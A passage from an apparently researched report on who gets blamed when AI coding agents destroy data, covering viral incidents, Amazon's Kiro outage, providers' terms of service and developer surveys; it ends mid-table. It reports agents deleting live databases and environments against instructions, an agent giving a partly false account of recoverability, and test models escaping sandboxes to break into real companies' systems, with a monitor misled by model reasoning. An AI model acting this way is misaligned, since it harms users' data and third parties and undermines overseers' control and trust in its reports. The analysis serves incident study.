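TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and attributed the loss to a "human factor". Landymore (2026) observed in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this didn't quite rule out AI. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 later investigated and found that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved. TV4 had paid for the production, but it had no obvious reason to protect an AI product.

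Lindqvist thought the main problem was the failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors could recut the series, but the premiere moved to 2027.

Developers sometimes blame an agent for something it didn't do. One filed a bug report saying that Claude Code was resetting a project every ten minutes and erasing uncommitted changes. The cause turned out to be a tool the developer had built and left running. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the developer could have checked by turning off Claude Code for ten minutes.

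### The six cases side by side

| Case | Explicit instruction | Hard control | Backup | Victim's expertise | Self-criticism | Confession | Main target of blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Change nothing | None enforced the freeze | Rollback worked | Investor, not a programmer | Little at first | Long, partly false | Lemkin and Replit |
| Gemini CLI | Move files to a new folder | None stopped the moves | None reported | Product manager | Little | Long | The agent, in the owner's account |
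| Terraform | Leave the live system alone, by his later account | Permission checks off | Deleted too, then recovered | Teaches Terraform | Extensive | Brief apology | Grigorev |
| 48,000 files | Leave the originals alone | No built-in sandbox without WSL2 | No current remote copy | Working developer | Admitted the missing copy | Short report of damage | Craig |
| Matplotlib | No order to attack, by the operator's account | None known | Not relevant | Maintainer, not the user | Not relevant | Apology | The operator |
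| Swedish television | Not established | Not established | Failed | Production company | TV4 cited human error | None | AI, then human error |

These six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish them. Even if each of the six features from instruction to confession were only a yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways, so nearly all the combinations are untested. The cases also differ in date, forum and how much the victim lost. Nobody has counted the comments, so the last column is a rough judgement of which criticism dominated.

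The six famous stories are also unusual because people heard about them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that incident databases rely heavily on news reports, which favour stories that are novel, emotional or have a human angle. They instead searched screenshots and shared conversations on X for AI systems that secretly pursued their own goals or showed related behaviour, such as disregarding instructions. They found 698 incidents in six months. Most weren't deleted databases, but the number suggests how small a share of all incidents the six stories represent.

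Several of the accounts each depend largely on one person. Nobody has independently confirmed how many files Craig lost, and his Reddit post is gone. Anuraag worked out for himself what Gemini CLI had done. Grigorev's story is more credible than most because he had little to gain from looking careless, but his two versions emphasise different things. The television story changed completely within five days.

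### What goes with harsher user-blame

A missing backup is the factor most clearly linked to blaming the user. It was central to the criticism of Grigorev, Craig and Crane, who seem to have been treated more harshly than Lemkin, whose rollback worked. This makes sense, because a missing backup is a fault whatever caused the deletion, and commenters can point it out without knowing anything about junctions or state files.

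Some commenters also treated Grigorev as though he had no backups. His database was backed up every night, but the backups disappeared with it, and these commenters held that a copy the same command can delete isn't a backup. They are right about how people should store data, but that doesn't mean he was reckless, because the word "backup" was as misleading here as it was at Railway.

Users who have removed a protection or overruled a warning also tend to get more blame. In December 2025 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped his Mac's home directory while permission prompts were off. In tamnd's Hacker News thread, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, orliesaurus was "not surprised", because the setting that turns off the prompts has "dangerously" in its name and does exactly what the name describes. Grigorev's critics repeatedly brought up the advice he had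 overruled. SpicyLemonZest compared him to a senior developer who overrides a safeguard and leaves a junior to do the damage. The agent's warning had made the danger foreseeable, which increases the blame for an accident under the path model.

Expertise may also increase the blame a user receives. Some people excused Lemkin because Replit sells to non-programmers, but Grigorev teaches the program that deleted his database. One commenter, noting that Grigorev sells a product for "a thousand bucks a year", asked whether "I'm incompetent" was a good way to promote it. This fits the earlier finding that people tend to see someone knowledgeable as more of a cause. But Grigorev had also turned off the permission checks and overruled a warning, so his expertise may have mattered less than the mockery suggests.

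Self-criticism probably affects what people think of the victim's character more than whom they blame. Readers praised Grigorev's honesty but still blamed him, and much of the anger at Crane was about his refusal to accept fault. Unlike GitLab's engineer in 2017, Grigorev had no employer to share the blame.

The experiments with lay people suggested that an ignored instruction would shift blame to the agent. That fits Replit, where the agent made changes after Lemkin had told it to make none, and many people blamed the product. It doesn't fit Craig's case, perhaps because his agent was trying to delete only the test copy and wrote a faulty script, which looks more like a bug than disobedience. Timing may matter too. By September 2026 developers had been reading stories like these for more than a year, and many would have said that anyone still relying on a written instruction had been warned.

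The agents' confessions don't seem to have protected anyone. Lemkin and Crane both published the ones they got as evidence against the agent, and some readers criticized them for interrogating it at all. People enjoyed the confession Craig got mostly because it was funny. It was also the most useful, because he learned from it at once that something was wrong, whereas Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data.

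## What companies said in public and what their terms of service say

Crane, Grigorev and Craig each ran an agent made by another company. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's own agent on one of its services, and the service went down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error". The user was an Amazon employee, and because Amazon sells the agent to the public, it had a commercial reason to blame the employee rather than the agent.

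### Amazon's account of the Kiro interruption

The agent, Kiro, had been on the market since July 2025. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, use to track their spending. The incident affected only one region, in mainland China. The story became widely known on 19 February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

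According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but these engineers didn't. One senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and that outages like this one were "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did.

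Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company traced the interruption to a misconfigured role (in AWS, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and said the same problem could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". A New York Times reporter, quoted by GeekWire, called the rebuttal "the most prickly" he had seen from Amazon in years.

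The Financial Times had also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial was therefore only about which division had the outage. Amazon had already told the newspaper that both outages were user error.

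Despite their difference in tone, Amazon and the anonymous employees both describe an AI tool in use and an engineer with too much access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Amazon wrote its postmortem for internal use, so outsiders have to weigh the employees' accounts against that of a company with a product to protect.

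### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon is right about the permissions. A role limits what anyone using it can do, so a narrower one would have stopped Kiro, a faulty script or a tired engineer. Amazon's 2017 storage outage began when a person mistyped an input to an ordinary tool. Several outside commentaries, including LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), also treated the December interruption mainly as an access problem. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review.

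Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* answered that a person could have made the same error, but didn't. An engineer fixing a fault in a live service knows that deleting its environment will take it offline, and would rarely choose to do that. Permissions that are safe enough for people may therefore be unsafe for an agent that sometimes deletes a live environment. If that happened here, the interruption required both the broad permissions and the agent's decision, and correcting either would have prevented it.

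Unlike an ordinary tool, Kiro also chooses its own commands. According to a post on longform.social, the engineers asked it to fix a minor bug, and it decided to rebuild everything instead. The engineers chose to use Kiro and leave it unsupervised, but by that account they didn't choose the deletion.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* highlights the word "coincidence" below its headline. That word is harder to defend than "user error" because it implies that the AI made no difference. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

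In March, Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report, about an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one of several factors. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) linked trouble on the retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. These incidents involved the retail business rather than AWS, so they don't refute Amazon's explanation of the December interruption. But they suggest that the company itself was beginning to see a pattern.

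"User error" is also an odd name for what Amazon described, which was a failure of the system. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them either. Somebody set up the engineer's role, and somebody decided that an agent would inherit its operator's permissions. The label clears Kiro, which Amazon sells, without clearing Amazon of responsibility for those decisions.

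After the 2017 outage, by contrast, AWS mainly blamed the tool, but it was an internal tool, so AWS had no customers to reassure about it. A similar statement about Kiro would have addressed why the agent deleted a live environment, if it did, and why nothing stopped it. Amazon's remedies, which included mandatory peer review, fit this approach better than its public statement does.

Some evidence also supports the employees' use of the word "foreseeable". TechTarget cited a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, the company behind the survey, sells a tool for checking code, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, an employer that sets a target for using AI should expect some of its engineers to skip that check. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told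 TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI "a bit too much latitude".

### What the terms of service say

If a customer had lost a database to Kiro, the contract with Amazon would have mattered too. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as of February 2026. Kiro was not among the nine. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject, including who owns the output and who is responsible for it.

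The details vary, but the terms of service all give the user whatever rights the provider has in the output and make the user responsible for whether that output is correct and lawful.

| Provider | What the user accepts | How the provider limits its own exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate | Protects business customers against some claims over output, unless they ignored or disabled safety features |
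| Anthropic | Uses the service "solely at your own risk" | Caps its total liability at the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Replit | A warning that generated code may be "erroneous or incomplete" | Accepts no responsibility for accuracy, and users indemnify it |
| Cursor | Responsibility for unauthorised use, legal violations and submitted content | Users indemnify it against claims arising from these |
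| GitHub Copilot | Must ensure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe rights | Places full responsibility for suggestions on users |

A user who indemnifies a company promises to cover its losses if someone else makes a claim against it. She may therefore have to bear her own loss and also pay the provider's costs if her customers sue it. If a developer has paid Anthropic $240 and its agent destroys work worth $50,000, the liability cap limits her claim to $240, provided the cap holds up in court.

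Under these terms, a developer who accepts one suggested line has the same duty as one whose agent ran two hundred commands overnight. Treude found that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, so delegating a job counts as using a tool. Anthropic's terms mention "Actions", which include "system interactions", but the user bears the risk of those too.

Treude considers the arrangement coherent for a human who closely supervises an assistant, but less clearly adequate for an agent working alone. Trading ownership for responsibility also looks fairer when the output is code, because a developer who owns the code can be expected to test it. When an agent deletes a database, the user is responsible for the result but gets nothing worth owning.

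### A duty to check that leaves no record

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared contracts with the software that controls what agents may do. They collected documentation for four agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then went through nine steps in changing a program, from assigning the task to deploying the code. The steps include opening a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect), approving it, and merging it into the main code.

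The study examined five questions at each of nine steps: who may act, who did act, who must check the work, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. The product documentation answered most of these questions. The contracts didn't mention any of the nine steps in the sense programmers use. "Assignment", for example, meant transferring the contract to someone else. The contractual duty to check applied to output in general, not to any particular approval or merge.

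The documentation also didn't describe any record showing that the user had fulfilled this duty. An approval on GitHub shows that someone with the right permissions approved a change, but not what that person read or understood. GitHub's audit log doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only leaves comments, and its entries expire after 180 days. A developer who carefully inspects an agent's change but merges it without submitting a review leaves no record of the inspection. After a failure, she may have no way to show that she was more careful than someone who merged without reading the change.

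Cursor's documents contain the clearest mismatch. Its terms make users responsible for evaluating suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Cursor also offers a product that evaluates proposed changes and approves those below a risk level the user sets. The record doesn't show whether a person or the software made the judgement. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can delegate a task and remain responsible for it, but they leave the user answerable for a judgement that Cursor's software made.

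Another clause in Cursor's terms says that a user who turns on automatic execution accepts all its risks, including "data loss", and must provide suitable safeguards. It's unclear whether this clause supports Cursor's side of the argument over the PocketOS deletion. Farrag and Saber read a version last updated in August 2026, four months after the deletion, so it doesn't establish what Crane had agreed to. The clause also applies only to users who have enabled the feature. Crane said his agent was in Plan Mode, which would make it much less clear that he had accepted this risk.

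Farrag and Saber found 15 software mechanisms that hold up work until a check has taken place. For 13 of them, the user has to turn the mechanism on, can turn it off, or may be able to bypass it. One exception is GitHub's rule that its Copilot agent can't approve or merge its own pull request.

The study covers documents, so it doesn't show how teams work in practice. Other readers overturned five of its original eight claims that documentation didn't exist, which is a reason to be cautious about the remaining three. Most of the viral deletions bypassed pull requests because the agent ran a command directly on the user's files or a live system. The Kiro case is closer to the situation the study covers, since a second person's approval was one of the things missing.

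### Why a contract doesn't settle the blame

A contract can settle who pays when a provider and its customer disagree, but it does much less to settle disputes with anyone else. The car rental firms that lost their bookings were not parties to PocketOS's agreements with Cursor and Railway. Statutes and general legal duties, which Farrag and Saber deliberately left out of their analysis, can also limit a contract's effect between the parties that signed it.

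Under the path model, blame for an accident requires both a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so. A contract can assign the duty without providing the capacity. For example, making a user responsible for evaluating a command doesn't help her see that a key in a forgotten file can delete the whole account. Contracts that place the loss on the person closest to the agent can therefore help create a moral crumple zone.

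Contract wording can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with care. GitHub's terms for individual users explicitly require them to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the three volume-licensing documents they searched. It would be strange to blame an individual developer more than a corporate one for the same unread change because they had different subscriptions.

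All nine providers in Treude's study made users responsible in their terms, so customers of careful and reckless companies would have much the same contract. Such terms may settle who pays for the damage after a failure, but they don't help people decide whether the company was at fault, and people can still blame it if it was.

A user who accepted a clause warning of data loss has less excuse for being surprised when it happens, though Treude notes that developers may see the terms only when they open an account. The clause also counts against the provider, which evidently foresaw the danger. If a company advertises guardrails but disclaims responsibility in its contract, a customer who relied on the advertising has a fair complaint, even if she has no legal claim. Crane's criticism of Cursor's marketing is therefore worth considering, whatever terms he accepted.

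### Test agents that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Each company had made the model, arranged the test and run it without the usual safeguards in order to measure what the model could do, so there was no customer to blame. The argument was about how much of the fault lay in the set-up and how much in the model's conduct.

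On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and said they had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It acknowledged that it needed to strengthen their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers want) and its own protections and monitoring during tests. The announcement's title presented the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident".

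Much of the early criticism was about what OpenAI hadn't explained. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not said how failures in its internal controls might have allowed the break-in. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted a 13-point list of areas to explore. A few days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's brief update.

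OpenAI published a much fuller report in August, describing the models' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI admitted that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. In late June, staff had investigated suspicious activity linked to the same kind of test and advised that it didn't need to stop.

Redwood Research and METR, another independent evaluator, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June warning. Their review is therefore better evidence of what the models did than of how well OpenAI responded to earlier signs of trouble.

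In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said its prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test, had left internet access open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It also invoked the blameless postmortem, promising to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

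Some security professionals agreed that the set-up was the main problem. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, argued that OpenAI's case was mostly about containment and that the same lessons applied to Anthropic's. Others were suspicious of the disclosure itself. The analyst Chirag Mehta, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, parodied it as a boast that Anthropic was "much better than OpenAI" because "We got 3."

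On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. TechSpot called the wording "classic corpo-speak", although the document admitted more than the July report had. It also mentioned a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. A misconfigured environment can't explain that case, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

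Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and largely withdrew the company's July verdict. Anthropic still gave the configuration error as the immediate cause, but now said that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuit of their task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". noze noted the contradiction with the July verdict in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

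Commenters had raised the same problem about the PocketOS agent's confession, which also involved trusting a model's account of itself. The problem affected one of Anthropic's automated monitors too. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

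Anthropic had also run experiments in which it restarted the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

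The assessment traced part of the problem to a decision by Anthropic. While training Mythos 5, the company left out some exercises designed to teach models to respect limits. It doubted the exercises' quality, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. This explanation is more useful than blaming "the model" because it identifies a decision people could make differently.

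The revised account is more credible than the July one partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic, though some of its other conclusions suit the company better. Anthropic says that its newer models behave better. In its simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with 30% for the newer models. Anthropic also says that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but in simulated coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment about 60% of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did.

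These differences between models matter for Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the Kiro interruption. Amazon could give several agents the same task and broad permissions in a copy of the environment, and count how often each one deletes it. If Kiro deleted it much more often than the others, the role's permissions would still have been too broad, but it would be hard to call the agent's involvement a coincidence.

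## How pro-AI and anti-AI communities read the same failures

Unlike the companies in these disputes, most commenters have no product to protect, but some belong to communities that exist to support or oppose AI. Which side they are on doesn't reliably predict whether they blame the user or the agent when an agent fails. Some of the harshest comments about Jer Crane of PocketOS came from people who think AI agents are useless.

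### Insults in 25 subreddits

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured hostility in 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. They screened 74 subreddits by reading each one's name, description and 20 sample posts. They chose 21 devoted to the conflict over AI (15 anti-AI, four pro-AI and two mixed) and four large general ones, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

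A language model then labelled each post as toxic or not and chose one main target for each toxic post. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the discussion. Strong criticism of a company counted only if it was insulting.

To check the model's labels, three researchers judged 766 posts themselves. The model's toxicity labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model was worse at identifying targets. Of 88 posts that both the model and the researchers labeled toxic, the model labeled a different target in 30, though it confused the two sides in only five.

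| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | Main target of the toxic posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All communities devoted to the conflict | 64,776 | 30.0% | Mostly people |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

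About 24% of all posts in the pro-AI communities insulted anti-AI people, while about 3% of posts in the general communities insulted AI systems or companies. The pro-AI figures mostly reflect one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, which accounted for 94.3% of the posts. Its toxicity rate was 37.2%, compared with 9.8% for the other three pro-AI subreddits combined. The anti-AI communities also differed from one another. In r/clankers, named after a derogatory word for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked the systems rather than the people who use them.

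These figures measure insults rather than blame. "You kept no backups, so this is your fault" blames the user without being toxic, and a post calling AI enthusiasts idiots may not blame anyone. The labels also group people who use AI with people who promote it. A supporter who calls Crane an idiot for having no backups and a sceptic who calls him an idiot for trusting an agent would probably both count as attacking "pro-AI people".

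Zhang and colleagues analysed posts but not comments, where most arguments about incidents take place. They also had to drop posts without text, almost half of those in the conflict communities. Many of these communities are about art, and their members argue over copying and artists' livelihoods rather than technical issues such as access keys. Programming boards such as r/programming and r/webdev didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. The study is good evidence that communities for and against AI direct much of their hostility at each other, but it can't show whom either side would blame for a deleted database.

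### Developers who use agents and developers who don't

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 171 people who used coding agents at least monthly and 69 who didn't. Among those who answered the question, 90% of users and 94% of non-users agreed that a developer whose agent writes defective code should be "just as accountable as if they had written the code themselves".

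The two groups disagreed about much else. When asked who should write an implementation and check it with tests, 66% of users said mainly or only the agent, compared with 21% of non-users. Trust in AI tools also rose with use (a correlation of 0.58). So developers' opinions of agents seem to make little difference to whether they hold the agents' users accountable, at least for defective code.

Developers can inspect code before releasing it, but it is harder to inspect a command that deletes a database in nine seconds. Ververs and colleagues didn't ask about the agent's maker, so a respondent could hold the user fully accountable and still blame the company. People who don't use agents aren't necessarily against them. Some of the non-users had tried one once or twice, and most used some kind of AI tool. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, mostly in Germany,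 so the percentages don't describe developers in general.

### Supporters who blame the user, and supporters who blame the vendor

A supporter who blames the user can argue that agents work well for people who have learned to limit them. In the same survey, 91% of agent users said AI tools made them more productive. If one customer loses a database and others with the same agent don't, the supporter would look first at what the customers did differently. On this argument, blaming the agent would teach the unlucky customer nothing and might persuade other people to give up something useful. A Hacker News commenter who blamed Crane wrote, "Live on the cutting edge? Be prepared to fall off!" On this view, early adopters accept some risk in exchange for getting a technology's benefits before everyone else.

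The comparison with other customers is the weak point. If an agent deletes something important in one session out of ten thousand, most careless users will never lose anything either, through luck rather than skill.

Other supporters blame the vendor because they want to keep using the product. Crane, the clearest example, remained enthusiastic about AI while blaming Cursor and Railway. After Replit's product deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, similarly called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", Fortune reported.

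The best argument for this view is that a vendor can add a safeguard once for all its customers. Otherwise, users have to learn the lesson one at a time, often by losing something. These failures are also hard for users to catch. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced agent users and found that the failures respondents considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

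People who use agents don't always defend them. Mittal and colleagues also searched 163,487 posts on eight subreddits about AI agents and language models, and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. These posts came from communities such as r/ClaudeAI and r/Cursor, where one might expect loyalty to the product. One user, whose words they paraphrased, complained that the agent needed so much "babysitting" that doing the work alone would have been faster. But users who report a failure don't necessarily blame the agent, and some of these users may have blamed themselves.

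### Sceptics who blame the tool, and sceptics who blame the user

Some sceptics think agents are unfit for work near anything valuable. In *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database*, a discussion of the PocketOS deletion on the technology news site Slashdot, one commenter quoted an old saying that a computer can never be held accountable and so "must never make a management decision".

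Tomahawk, on Slashdot (2026), pointed out that the agent had found the key by itself and that nobody had given it permission to delete anything. Another commenter argued that an organisation can't lock everything away, so it relies on its employees to understand that being able to do something doesn't mean they should, and that an AI ought to follow the same rule. This is probably the best case against the agent. If it uses any key it can find, its user has to secure the whole computer to a standard that most workplaces have never needed for their staff.

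A Hacker News commenter thought accidents like the one at PocketOS were to be expected, because language models are "story generators" and someone accidentally deleting a live database is "a common and compelling story". There is no evidence that this explains what happened there.

Other sceptics share this low opinion of the agent and blame the user for trusting it. The PocketOS story also reached Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, in a thread sarcastically titled *Embrace the future, luddites*. One commenter there called the model "a fancy fucking autocomplete". Another described Crane as dumb enough to give "a glorified Markov chain" full access to his infrastructure. A Markov chain is a much simpler kind of program that picks each word from the few before it. Someone else compared him to a dog owner who leaves a dirty litter box in the living room and then shouts at the dog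 for eating from it, even though the dog doesn't know any better.

The crude comparison contains a serious argument that if an agent can't learn from a mistake, blaming it achieves nothing, and only the person who connected it to something valuable could have acted differently. That person had also been warned. Even a Lemmy commenter who claimed not to follow the subject remembered an earlier case of an AI deleting a large amount of data. In terms of the path model, the user could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

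This is too hard on Crane in one respect, because he didn't know what the key could do. It is also unfair to expect customers to know what sceptics know about language models when companies advertise their agents as ready for serious work. A sceptic who believes an agent is unfit for a job has good reason to blame the company that sells it for that job, as well as the customer who believed the advertising.

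### The same verdict from both camps

AI supporters and sceptics are both drawn to blaming the user, but for opposite reasons. Supporters think the user mishandled a good tool, and would tell him to fix his backups and carry on. Sceptics think he was wrong to trust a bad tool, and would tell him to disconnect the agent.

A lot of user-blame has little to do with AI. One Slashdot commenter who called Crane negligent criticised him for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software without paying much attention to the code, and added that "he didn't even have backups". Only an AI sceptic would complain about the vibe coding, but anyone might complain about the missing backups. People on Lemmy also laughed at the three-month-old backup, and they would presumably have laughed just as hard if a faulty disk had destroyed the data.

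The professional rule that developers answer for their own systems probably does more than either camp's opinion of AI to explain why people blame the user when an agent fails. It would also explain why AI users and non-users gave nearly the same answer about accountability.

Votes can hide the differences that do exist. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 sceptics read a thread, and each votes for one comment.

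| Whom they blame | Supporters | Sceptics | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| The vendor | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The agent | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A comment saying only "this is your own fault" gets 55 votes, 25 of them from AI sceptics, and goes to the top. If it also said that the user had mishandled an excellent tool, the sceptics might not vote for it. A forum can therefore seem to have a firm consensus when its members agree on little except whom to blame.

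### What a verdict reveals about the commenter

In the same invented thread, 30 of the 55 people who blame the user are supporters, so knowing that someone blames the user raises the chance that they are a supporter only slightly, from 50% to about 55%. Blaming the agent is a clearer sign of someone's camp in the example, because only sceptics do it. It may be less clear in real threads, since Mittal and colleagues' posts suggest that plenty of regular users find fault with their agents too.

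Real comments are just as hard to classify. In jeremyccrane's thread, 827a, who compared the agent to a tractor, also wrote that if an AI is physically capable of misbehaving, "it might". That could have come from a satisfied user who tightly restricts agents or from someone who refuses to use them. In the essay that Brajeshwar posted, the writer told Crane "you can't blame a tool for your own mistakes", which sounds like a defence of AI, but he also wrote that he was "not one to blindly defend AI". On Lemmy, a commenter who had been vibe coding for months, apparently to avoid being fired, still blamed whoever was in charge of the agent and compared the accident to leaving a three-year-old within reach of a panther.

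PC Gamer's reporter took the PocketOS story as another example of why "over-reliance on AI" is bad. The criticism could apply to the person relying on the AI, the AI itself, or both.

People's reasons for assigning blame are a better guide to their views on AI than whom they blame. Someone who calls a language model "autocomplete" is probably a sceptic, though some people who use one every day would say the same.

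### Research on attitudes and blame

No published study seems to test directly whether being for or against AI changes whom people blame when an agent fails. The closest work concerns other beliefs about AI.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) examined whether people think it makes sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as its designer and its user. Those who emphasised the AI's agency tended to blame developers more, while those who objected to blaming machines tended to blame developers less. This is only a correlation, based on how participants explained their judgments, but it suggests that a commenter who insists an agent is only a tool may also blame its maker less.

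According to *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such relationship among their mock jurors, though they asked only about everyday AI systems. In any case, someone who is sure that AI has no mind can be pro-AI or anti-AI.

The interviews in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* are a little more relevant. People who didn't use AI, or knew little about it, also blamed humans for what it did, though they had no obvious reason to defend it. So people can blame a human for AI's failures without having a reason to defend AI.

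### How to test it

Researchers could recruit developers from both camps and measure their attitudes before mentioning any failure. They should ask separately whether people approve of AI, use it, and expect it to work, because one doesn't always imply the others, as the reluctant vibe coder on Lemmy shows. Each participant would then read one randomly chosen version of a story about a deleted database, score every party's blame from 0 to 100, and say what the user should do next.

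In one version, the user takes every precaution a careful developer would, with a key that has limited permissions, approval prompts and tested backups, but the agent gets around the limits and destroys a day's work. Supporters who blame users for carelessness should blame this user much less. Sceptics who think nobody should trust an agent should change their scores less than supporters do.

In another version, an ordinary script rather than an agent deletes a careless user's database. AI supporters who blame the user equally in both cases are probably applying the usual rule about backups. If they blame the user more when an agent deleted the database, they may be protecting AI.

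Researchers would need about 190 people from each camp per story to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in blame scores between the camps, if scores varied as widely as in Carro and Lagnado's second study. They would need about twice as many to detect a 10-point difference in how much each camp's scores change between stories.

Researchers could then check the results against real threads. One group would label each comment's verdict without seeing the commenter's name or forum, and another would judge the commenter's attitude toward agents from posts written before the incident. Mittal and colleagues' collection would help them find discussions of failures, but they would have to gather the comments themselves. Some people have probably commented on several incidents, from Replit to Craig's 48,000 files. If someone blamed Replit in 2025 and Craig in 2026, either the facts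 of the two cases mattered or their opinion of agents had changed, and their earlier posts might show which.

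## How the viral stories compare with incident reports and session records

Developers mostly argue about a few famous failures. Agents also fail every day without attracting attention, and bug reports and saved conversations record some of these failures. These records suggest that agents often break their users' rules, as they do in the viral stories, but rarely destroy anything the user can't recover.

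### Thirty failures from bug reports

For the study published in November 2026, Yan searched the public issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found 1,161 candidate issues. A script ranked them by whether they mentioned an action with consequences, a limit the user had expected to hold, and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read 90 of the highest-ranked issues and 16 from an earlier search. Of these 106 issues, 28 qualified, and they yielded 30 episodes because one thread contained reports from three people.

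Yan then compared the limit each user had relied on with what the software enforced.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
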